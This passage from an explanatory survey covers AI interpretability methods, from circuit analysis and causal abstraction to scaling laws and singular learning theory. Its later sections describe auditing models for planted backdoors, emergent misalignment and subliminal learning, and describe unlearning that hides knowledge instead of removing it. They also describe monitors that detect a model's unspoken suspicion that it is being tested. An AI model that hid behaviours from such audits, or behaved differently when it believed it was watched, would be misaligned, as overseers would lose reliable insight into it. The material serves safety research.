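These neurons are high-level, so the useful explanation didn't depend on understanding every weight below them. A prediction is more convincing when researchers make it before anyone has seen the failure, as they did with the circuit for closing nested lists. Knowing the mechanism can also help researchers choose where to intervene, although the emoticon edit had side effects even when they chose the part well.

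Kästner and Crook accept that knowing a model's mechanism won't be enough to predict all the effects of using it in society. These effects also depend on who uses it and for what.

### Can a short explanation capture a large network?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They classify neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect AI to be different.

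They add that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

A network with a narrow ability can have a short explanation. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 parameters, but one line of ordinary code does the same job. A short explanation works here because the network is an inefficient way to add. A short explanation is much less likely to work for a whole language model, because large models can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, far too many to describe in a paragraph.

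Kästner and Crook respond to such worries by arguing that researchers don't need to examine every parameter separately, because patterns repeat. For instance, curve detectors for different angles have nearly the same weights, just rotated, so one description covers them all. Software can do some of the work, and an explanation can stop at whatever level of detail answers the question. This makes the task smaller, but nobody knows how much of a language model consists of patterns that repeat so neatly.

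Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry that a short explanation keeps the main pattern and drops the rare exceptions, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning in one dataset but responded to quite different sentences in another.

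These are real failures, but the objection applies to any short explanation. A scaling law leaves out rare cases altogether, whereas studying the CLIP neurons explained one such case. The article dates from May 2025, before researchers found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement or decomposed the parameters of a small language model. Its claim that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" needs updating, although neither result comes close to explaining a whole frontier model.

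They also observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and they take this to mean that organisation matters more than individual parts. It could also mean that models have redundant parts. Some components clearly matter, such as the five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for mathematics problems.

### One behaviour, several circuits

Even an explanation that passes its tests may have rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this with simple logic:

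- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit in it. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

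Starting from algorithms and working down to neurons didn't solve the problem. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, even after interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

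Some of this ambiguity comes from a lenient test, which a circuit can pass by giving the right answers by itself, even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. For example, the six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her crown" failed only when the ablations were adversarial. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also justify leaving out the parts it ignores.

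Other cases are ambiguous because the network has more than one route to the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. Suppose parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is. Removing just one part doesn't change the output, so ablating parts one at a time would make both look unimportant. Either part is enough on its own, so a search for a sufficient circuit could return either. Removing both does change the output, which shows that each was a backup for the other. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for this problem.

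The same difficulty arises in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task, and attributes this to superposition. The proof relies on the very large number of possible combinations of parts. To illustrate, suppose six parts add 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer. The pairs 6 + 1, 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 all add 7, so if a lead of 7 is enough for that answer to win, there are three circuits with no part in common. With 40 parts there are about a trillion combinations, and many will have nearly the same total.

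*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds evidence of such non-uniqueness in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested models from three families and found alternative circuits more often when a model's confidence in its answer was low. This might seem to conflict with the illustration above, where a bigger lead leaves room for more winning combinations, but the study tested every subset of one group of neurons, not every circuit in the model.

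No single circuit is clearly the best. Choosing the smallest is an obvious rule, but Sun and Toneva note that finding it is computationally intractable. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a tradeoff in the size of the units that make up a circuit. Circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task, but they also look similar for different tasks because they mostly contain the same MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next.

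How much this matters depends partly on whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws a parallel with degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is more concerning because it found that reasonable choices of method led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

These findings undermine the idea that careful work from the bottom up will lead to a single explanation of a behaviour. A researcher who finds one working circuit has shown that the network contains it, but still has to check for others. Someone who only wants to predict or change the behaviour may be able to accept several explanations, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics.

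### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its basic units are patterns of activity across many neurons. In the terms used here, it falls between global and local explanation, because it examines the model's activations but not how individual neurons and weights produce them.

A simple version works like this:

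1. Choose a concept, such as honesty, and write prompts that call for honest answers and others that call for dishonest ones.
2. Record the activations at some layer and average them for each set.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
4. Measure how far new activations point in that direction, or add the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one gives the direction (2, −1). The dot product with this direction is 5 for the honest average and 0 for the dishonest one, so it separates the two. Adding the direction to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the honest average.

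The method doesn't require knowing which neurons matter or how later layers use them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge. They conclude that safety work can make significant progress without understanding mechanisms.

Unlike a catalogue of parts, this method requires researchers to choose the concept first, so they are unlikely to find something they hadn't thought of. The direction may also capture whatever else differs between the two sets of prompts, such as their tone. Reading a concept from activations is weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. The title refers to a 2009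 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Adding the direction and watching the behaviour change is better evidence, but it still doesn't explain what the model does with the direction.

Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability rather than a rival to it, because a working part of a mechanism can be spread over many neurons.

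### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about where to start, and many use a framework by David Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to AI and illustrates it with a cash register. The last column of this table applies the framework to the network that adds modulo 113.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Modular addition |
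|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | It adds prices | It finds a + b modulo 113 |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Points on circles, combined by trigonometry |
| Implementation | What carries out these steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | Particular attention heads, neurons and weights |

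The three levels are different questions about the same system, not parts of different sizes, so even a single adder inside the 6502 microprocessor can be described at all three. In these terms, working upward mostly means going from the implementation to the algorithm.

Marr thought that people should start at the computational level, with what a system does and why. To understand how birds fly, they should study aerodynamics before the material of feathers. He et al. think that AI research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. This could be a problem in research on deception, for example. Before looking for a deception circuit, researchers need to decide what counts as lying for a language model, as opposed to making a mistake or playing a role, and they can't learn that from a list of weights.

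Each level limits what is possible at the others. Knowing that a network does modular addition narrows the search to algorithms that wrap around. If its attention is fixed, the network can't use attention to multiply, which is a step in the clock algorithm. A researcher who knows both the task and the wiring has fewer possibilities to check than one who knows only the task or only the wiring.

### Where researchers actually begin

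Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology have a similar view. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the search for a mechanism usually begins with a phenomenon to explain. Researchers then look at the parts, how they are organised, and the larger system they belong to, which William Bechtel calls looking "down, around and up".

On this view, no level is more real than the others. A neuron's firing is one step in a mechanism for recognising a face, and is itself produced by the opening and closing of ion channels. The best level depends on whether someone wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. The paper therefore argues that researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, since explaining something by its mechanism doesn't require starting with the smallest parts. This is a fair defence of mechanistic explanation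 in general, but it gives up the stronger claim that the smallest parts are the right place to start.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* adds that the choice of unit is a hypothesis. Researchers who find a neuron that seems to detect something should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information without it. They should also interpret ablations carefully. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging it causes only temporary problems. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions needed for singing. Removing an attention head from a language model can also affect other components, since later ones can partly make up for the loss.

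The same paper cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though the components carrying it out changed. If that is common, the algorithm is a more stable thing to explain than any list of components, and it may also be less affected by rival circuits.

In practice, few projects work purely from the bottom up. The study of the curve circuit began with neurons that already seemed to detect curves. The studies of the circuits for subject-verb agreement and for the capital of Texas began with a task the researchers had chosen. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition come closest to a purely bottom-up approach, because they divide up a network before anyone has picked a behaviour to explain. But parameter decomposition still evaluates its pieces by their effect on the model's output, and Bushnaq and colleagues chose the sentence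 about the princess before looking for its circuit.

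## How can explanations of the parts be connected to explanations of the whole?

A catalogue of a network's circuits and its loss curve describe the same network, so if both are right, there should be a way to get from one to the other, even though neither directly shows the other. Some researchers start from neurons and try to work up to an algorithm, while others start from a large-scale quantity, such as the loss, and try to work out what it implies about the parts.

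### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple algorithm correctly describes what a network's parts do. The test changes the same intermediate value in both and checks that their outputs still agree. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c, so some group of neurons should hold the partial sum a + b. The test, an interchange intervention, has three steps:

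1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record that group's activations, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but the swap would also give 12, as 1 + (5 + 6), if the neurons held b + c instead. Recording from (4, 5, 9) is a better test, because the first hypothesis still predicts 12 and the second predicts 15. Strictly, the network and the algorithm have to give the same output for every pair of inputs. With single digits there are a million pairs, so researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps on which the two agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

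In the strict version of the theory, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. The network can still be much more tangled than the algorithm. For example, the activations that hold a + b may also vary with c, as long as swapping them transfers only the sum.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not", and an algorithm could compute the answer phrase by phrase. A BERT model that got 88% of the hardest examples right partly matched the algorithm's steps, but an older kind of network that got 46% right did not.

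A variable spread over many neurons needs a more flexible method. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations that puts the variable on a few of the new axes, then swaps only the values on those axes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to cover such variables and shows that it can also describe ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering. DAS works on language models of moderate size; *Position* (2026) cites a study that used it to match Alpaca-7B to algorithms with two yes-or-no variables.

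### Passing the test for the wrong reason

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction to rotations, which are fairly modest changes of coordinates. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves by some map. One assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then read the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and write whatever activations lead to the required output.

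They also tested this on a task in which a story mentions Juana and Kristi, and the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on Pythia language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With linear maps on a 410-million-parameter model, interchange accuracy approached 100% only after full training. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless the researcher also restricts the kind of map allowed.

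Limiting causal abstraction to linear maps has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have nonlinear representations. But the limit rests on an assumption about how networks store information, which causal abstraction alone can't establish.

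Even a linear swap can mislead, because it may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces and so activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. To study this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. After a successful swap, they switched a pathway off to see whether the success had depended on it.

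DAS was good at finding these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models containing the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on a pronoun task came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found signs of the problem in at most 0.8% of successful swaps. When they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on unusual activity in later layers.

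Measuring how far the swapped activations lie from normal ones was often worse than chance at identifying these false successes. A better check keeps the later neurons within their normal ranges and measures how much of the answer remains. This worked well unless every neuron in the planted pathway stayed within its own normal range and only their combination was unusual.

An average score also hides where an interpretation fails. A score of 90% could mean that the algorithm fits 90% of inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore sort inputs by whether an interpretation explains them well, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. An interpretation can also be consistent with the network but useless. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that a description that merges all of a system's states into one still passes consistency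 tests.

With these cautions, causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a group of neurons carries out a step in an algorithm. It covers one task at a time, though, and doesn't explain how the loss over all text depends on such algorithms.

### A power law built from skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive a scaling law from the idea that a network learns many separate skills. They assume that it either has a skill or doesn't, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of tokens that need skill number k is

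p_k = k^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each token needs just one skill, and its loss is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, the average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a)n^−α/(α ζ(α+1)),

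which is a power law in n. With α = 1, the first 10 skills cover 94.2% of tokens and the first 100 cover 99.4%. Learning ten times as many skills therefore cuts the uncovered share to about a tenth, from 5.8% to 0.6%.

To get a law in terms of network size, they assume every skill takes the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned, n, is then proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the exponent for size is α. For data, they assume the network must see each skill a fixed number of times. Rarer skills need more text, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). With α = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the data.

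This predicted link between the exponents doesn't fit the Chinchilla results very well. The 2024 constants gave an exponent of 0.348 for parameters, from which the skills model predicts 0.258 for data, but the fitted value was 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the network starts learning one skill as it finishes another. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results.

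The skills model explains how abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to classify the sum of three particular bits as odd or even. It learned each subtask fairly suddenly, at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

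In real text, most tokens become easier to predict at several model sizes, not just one, which fits the theory only if several skills contribute to the same token. To look for skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, since similar gradients suggest that the same weights matter. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the scaling of the Pythia models. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

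Power-law frequencies also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found them in the board positions of games played by AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. But Cagnetta and colleagues derived a data exponent from correlations in text without assuming separate skills, so a power law in the loss is not good evidence that such skills exist. A known circuit whose formation visibly changes the loss would be better evidence.

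### Induction heads

The best-known circuit of this kind completes repeated patterns. If "Durs" was followed by "leys" earlier in a text, the circuit makes "leys" more likely after the next "Durs". It uses two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each token information about the token before it. The second, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's score.

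Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 is like choosing among a third fewer options. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the overall loss curve also had a visible bump.

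The changes on individual tokens match the mechanism. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models got better at completing repeated mentions of "Dursleys". But every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley", so they got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which general improvement wouldn't explain.

The timing could still be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which allows a single layer to form induction heads that normally require two. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning that they normally lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

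Later work on small networks supports the connection. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to choose the right label from examples in its context. It first learned to guess between the two labels present. Its loss then dropped suddenly to near zero as induction heads formed. Early in training, heads in the first layer also contributed directly to the answer, but by the end, cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

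The claim about large models looks weaker now. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. Across 12 language models, the ability to learn a task from examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads began as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured a broader ability, so both results can be right. Induction heads may account for the early drop in loss and then be partly replaced by a more abstract mechanism.

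### Singular learning theory

Sudden changes like this one are a central subject of singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities after seeing n examples. For each region of similar settings, the theory defines a free energy F, which is lower for more probable regions:

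F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings in the region with loss within ε of L shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

The earlier network with two weights and loss ½(ab − 1)² shows why λ depends on more than the number of parameters. Any pair with ab = 1 is a solution, so the solutions form a curve. The acceptable settings form a strip around that curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If each weight instead had to take a particular value, the acceptable settings would form a small disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

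Now compare a simple solution with loss 0.10 and λ = 20 with a more accurate one that has loss 0.09 and λ = 100:

| Examples | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,821 | Simple |
| 91,400 | 9,368 | 9,368 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 100,276 | 91,382 | Accurate |

The two terms are equal at about 91,400 examples, where 0.01n = 80 log n. With fewer examples, the accurate solution's lower loss doesn't make up for the precision it needs. The loss term dominates beyond that point because n grows much faster than log n. The learner therefore switches to a different kind of solution as examples are added, even though the task hasn't changed.

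Researchers in developmental interpretability, a field based on this theory, hope to explain training as a series of such transitions. Simon and colleagues see them as pursuing the same goal as learning mechanics with different tools. However, the theory assumes that weights are sampled according to their probability, while gradient descent follows a single path through them. The n in the formula also counts examples, not training steps, so the calculation above can't predict when a transition will occur in a real training run.

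### Measuring one component at a time

To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers sample many weight settings close to the trained one, favouring those with low loss. The estimate is

λ ≈ n(average sampled loss − trained loss)/log n.

If n is 100,000 and the sampled settings have a loss 0.002 higher on average, λ is about 17.

The same formula works for a single attention head if researchers vary only that head's weights and freeze the rest. In work presented in 2025, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues did this throughout the training of a two-layer transformer. The heads' coefficients helped them see when the heads took on different roles and find a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens.

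A related measure, susceptibility, describes how a component would respond to a slight change in the data, such as a little more computer code. Retraining isn't necessary, because the response can be calculated from the same samples:

susceptibility ∝ −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here φ is the loss when only that component's weights vary, ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Suppose the settings of a head that raise φ also tend to make the network relatively better at code. The covariance is then negative. Adding code to the data would make those settings more probable and raise the average φ, so the susceptibility is positive.

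In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues calculated such responses for the heads of a transformer with 3 million parameters. The pattern of responses to different kinds of text separated induction heads from heads that handle common sequences. In 2026, Gordon and colleagues applied a similar method to Pythia-14M, grouping tokens by the responses they caused. Many of the groups were easy to interpret, such as those for grammatical patterns or mathematical notation, and about half matched features from sparse autoencoders.

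These results are promising because the method starts from the loss, a property of the whole network, and recovers differences between its parts that circuit research had found in other ways. But the models are tiny, and a head's susceptibility doesn't show what the head computes. To learn that, researchers still have to examine its attention patterns and weights.

### Renormalisation

Physicists use renormalisation to move from a fine description of a system to a coarse one. In a magnet, for example, they can replace each small block of atoms with a single average atom, adjust the strength of the interactions to match, and repeat. With each step, some details matter less and others matter more. Greenspan and colleagues want to treat neural networks in a similar way in a research plan they call scale-aware interpretability.

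A method of this kind would start with a set of features, a scale, a quantity to preserve (such as performance on a task) and a tolerable error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter, with a limit on how much the discarded ones could change the result. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible scales:

| Scale | A coarse description keeps | It discards |
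|---|---|---|
| Noise level in an image generator | Overall composition and rough shapes | Textures and edges |
| Length of text in a language model | Setting, speaker, topic and tone | Grammar and the meaning of single tokens |
| Number of features in a sparse autoencoder | One feature for "scientist" | Separate features for Einstein, Turing and others |

What counts as a detail depends on the question. Grammar might be irrelevant to a model's choice of topic but essential to its choice between "is" and "are".

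The most ambitious part of the plan is the limit on error, which relies on a property called separation of scales. Suppose a network's output is 5a + 2b + 0.1c + 0.05d, and each of the four features always lies between −1 and 1. Discarding c and d then changes the output by at most 0.15. Such a limit is stronger than a good average score, and it would be valuable in safety work, where a rare failure may matter more than typical behaviour. It also goes beyond closure, which doesn't by itself limit the error from an unusual disturbance.

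The guarantee would fail if a later layer multiplied d by 100, since d could then change the output by 5. Physicists call details that seem to fade but still affect large-scale behaviour "dangerously irrelevant". A similar problem has already occurred in parameter decomposition under adversarial ablation.

This is still mainly a research programme. Physicists usually know which scale to use, such as distance or energy, but nobody has established the natural scale for a neural network, or whether there is just one. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model that shows how features combine across scales, and then for a general tool that could do for this theory what sparse autoencoders did for superposition. They expect to prove separation of scales first in simple models under restricted conditions, and accept that the guarantees may weaken in realistic models. The tool may also require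 too much computation for the largest models.

### How the two fields could help each other

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to depend on each other. Interpretability can provide the meanings missing from a theory of training, but it is still largely qualitative and relies on people's judgement.

Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in the activations, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, that each part matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated computations are made of simpler ones. The theory could test these assumptions by showing when training produces networks like this. The assumption about directions is especially important for causal abstraction, because Sutter and colleagues showed that the method proves almost nothing without some restriction on how networks encode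 information. If theorists could derive linear encoding from the data and the training rule, researchers would have a much better reason to restrict themselves to linear maps.

The theory could also explain why a mechanism forms. Simon and colleagues compare this to evolution in biology. An anatomist can describe how an organ works without knowing how it evolved, but its evolutionary history explains why it exists and why it has some of its odder features. Similarly, an account of training might explain why a transformer develops induction heads early and why larger models later come to rely on other heads.

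Examples of interpretability research helping learning theory are easier to find than examples of the reverse. Learning theorists have often studied very simplified data, and interpretability research has given them specific mechanisms to explain. After researchers found induction heads, theorists began to study how these heads develop during training. Nanda and colleagues found that a network doing modular addition used waves, which prompted similar work on why networks use waves for arithmetic.

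## Which kind of explanation serves which purpose?

A developer planning a training run needs to know how much data to buy, while a safety researcher may need to know why a model answered an English question in Russian. Questions like the researcher's often call for intermediate methods, such as representation engineering, which work with patterns in a layer's activations.

| Purpose | Explanation that serves it best | Evidence so far |
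|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | Global: scaling laws | Laws fitted to small runs give useful estimates of a larger model's loss |
| Setting hyperparameters | Global: μP | Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model worked at 6.7 billion |
| Diagnosing a behaviour | Intermediate, or local for a narrow question | Descriptions of activations led Anthropic to faulty training data |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | Intermediate or local | Both have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted |
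| Monitoring | Intermediate: probes and activation-to-text tools | Anthropic runs such monitors, but not as its main defence |
| Editing | Local for one narrow habit, intermediate for a general tendency | An edit by hand changed emoticons, with side effects; steering made a model act less as if it were being tested |
| Scientific understanding | Both | Circuits showed how a small network adds, and global theories why it learned to so late |

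Global explanations suit the first two purposes because the questions are about large-scale quantities, and a single training run shows whether an answer is right. They are much less useful for explaining behaviour, since two models with the same loss can act quite differently. Researchers disagree about how much detail the other purposes require.

### Neurons as safety tools

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are interpretable in general, but a neuron can be useful before that is settled. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on several safety tasks in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the J-lens's translation of what each neuron adds to the residual stream. The method needs no labelled examples or training.

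The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many activations to fit its labels, while a neuron responds only to what it learned in pretraining. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet, as with a new kind of attack. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

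Earlier work gives another reason to combine neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but that the two need different activation patterns. So one such neuron firing doesn't reveal much. The paper did, however, use safety neurons to detect unsafe outputs before the model wrote them.

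Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

- backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger;
- emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples makes a model harmful in general;
- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem to have nothing to do with it.

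Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so knowledge of the original model's neurons still helps in understanding the fine-tuned model. An audit based on this knowledge can use the weights alone, which is useful for finding backdoors because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could try prompts for months and see nothing wrong.

Learned features can do a similar job. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned the models on harmful material such as bad medical advice, and checked which features had become stronger. The stronger features included ones for villains and gaslighting. Both approaches start from a version of the model that predates the problem. If a frontier model develops a problem gradually over a long training run, it may be hard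 to say which earlier version to compare it with.

The neurons were perhaps most informative about unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen body of text. Developers usually judge it by whether the model gets worse at questions on the subject. But accuracy falls whether the model has lost the knowledge or just stopped using it, so a developer can't tell from the test score alone that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide it rather than remove it. The methods that worked on a wider range of questions seemed to do so through something like a backdoor.

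### Turning activations into sentences

The J-lens translates activations into single words. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), writes whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
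2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

A second model is necessary because, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so there are no known correct descriptions to compare the generated ones with.

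The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error)/(average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions give 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, far higher than the J-lens, though the two tools were tested differently.

A description can score well and still contain false sentences, because the reward doesn't require it to be accurate or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that initial training. The verbaliser still produces false details. For example, it might respond to a passage about a historical dynasty by naming a king the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right even when a detail is wrong, and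 a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested it was already planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

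NLAs are most useful for detecting what a model doesn't write down. Suspicion of being tested appeared in NLA explanations of Claude more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. A working detector should show this pattern, although nobody can observe the suspicion directly to confirm it. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents with an NLA found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

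*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts people want to monitor. Both criticisms are right, so a single description is poor evidence. The criticisms matter less when researchers use the description only as a lead and check it in some other way.

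### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

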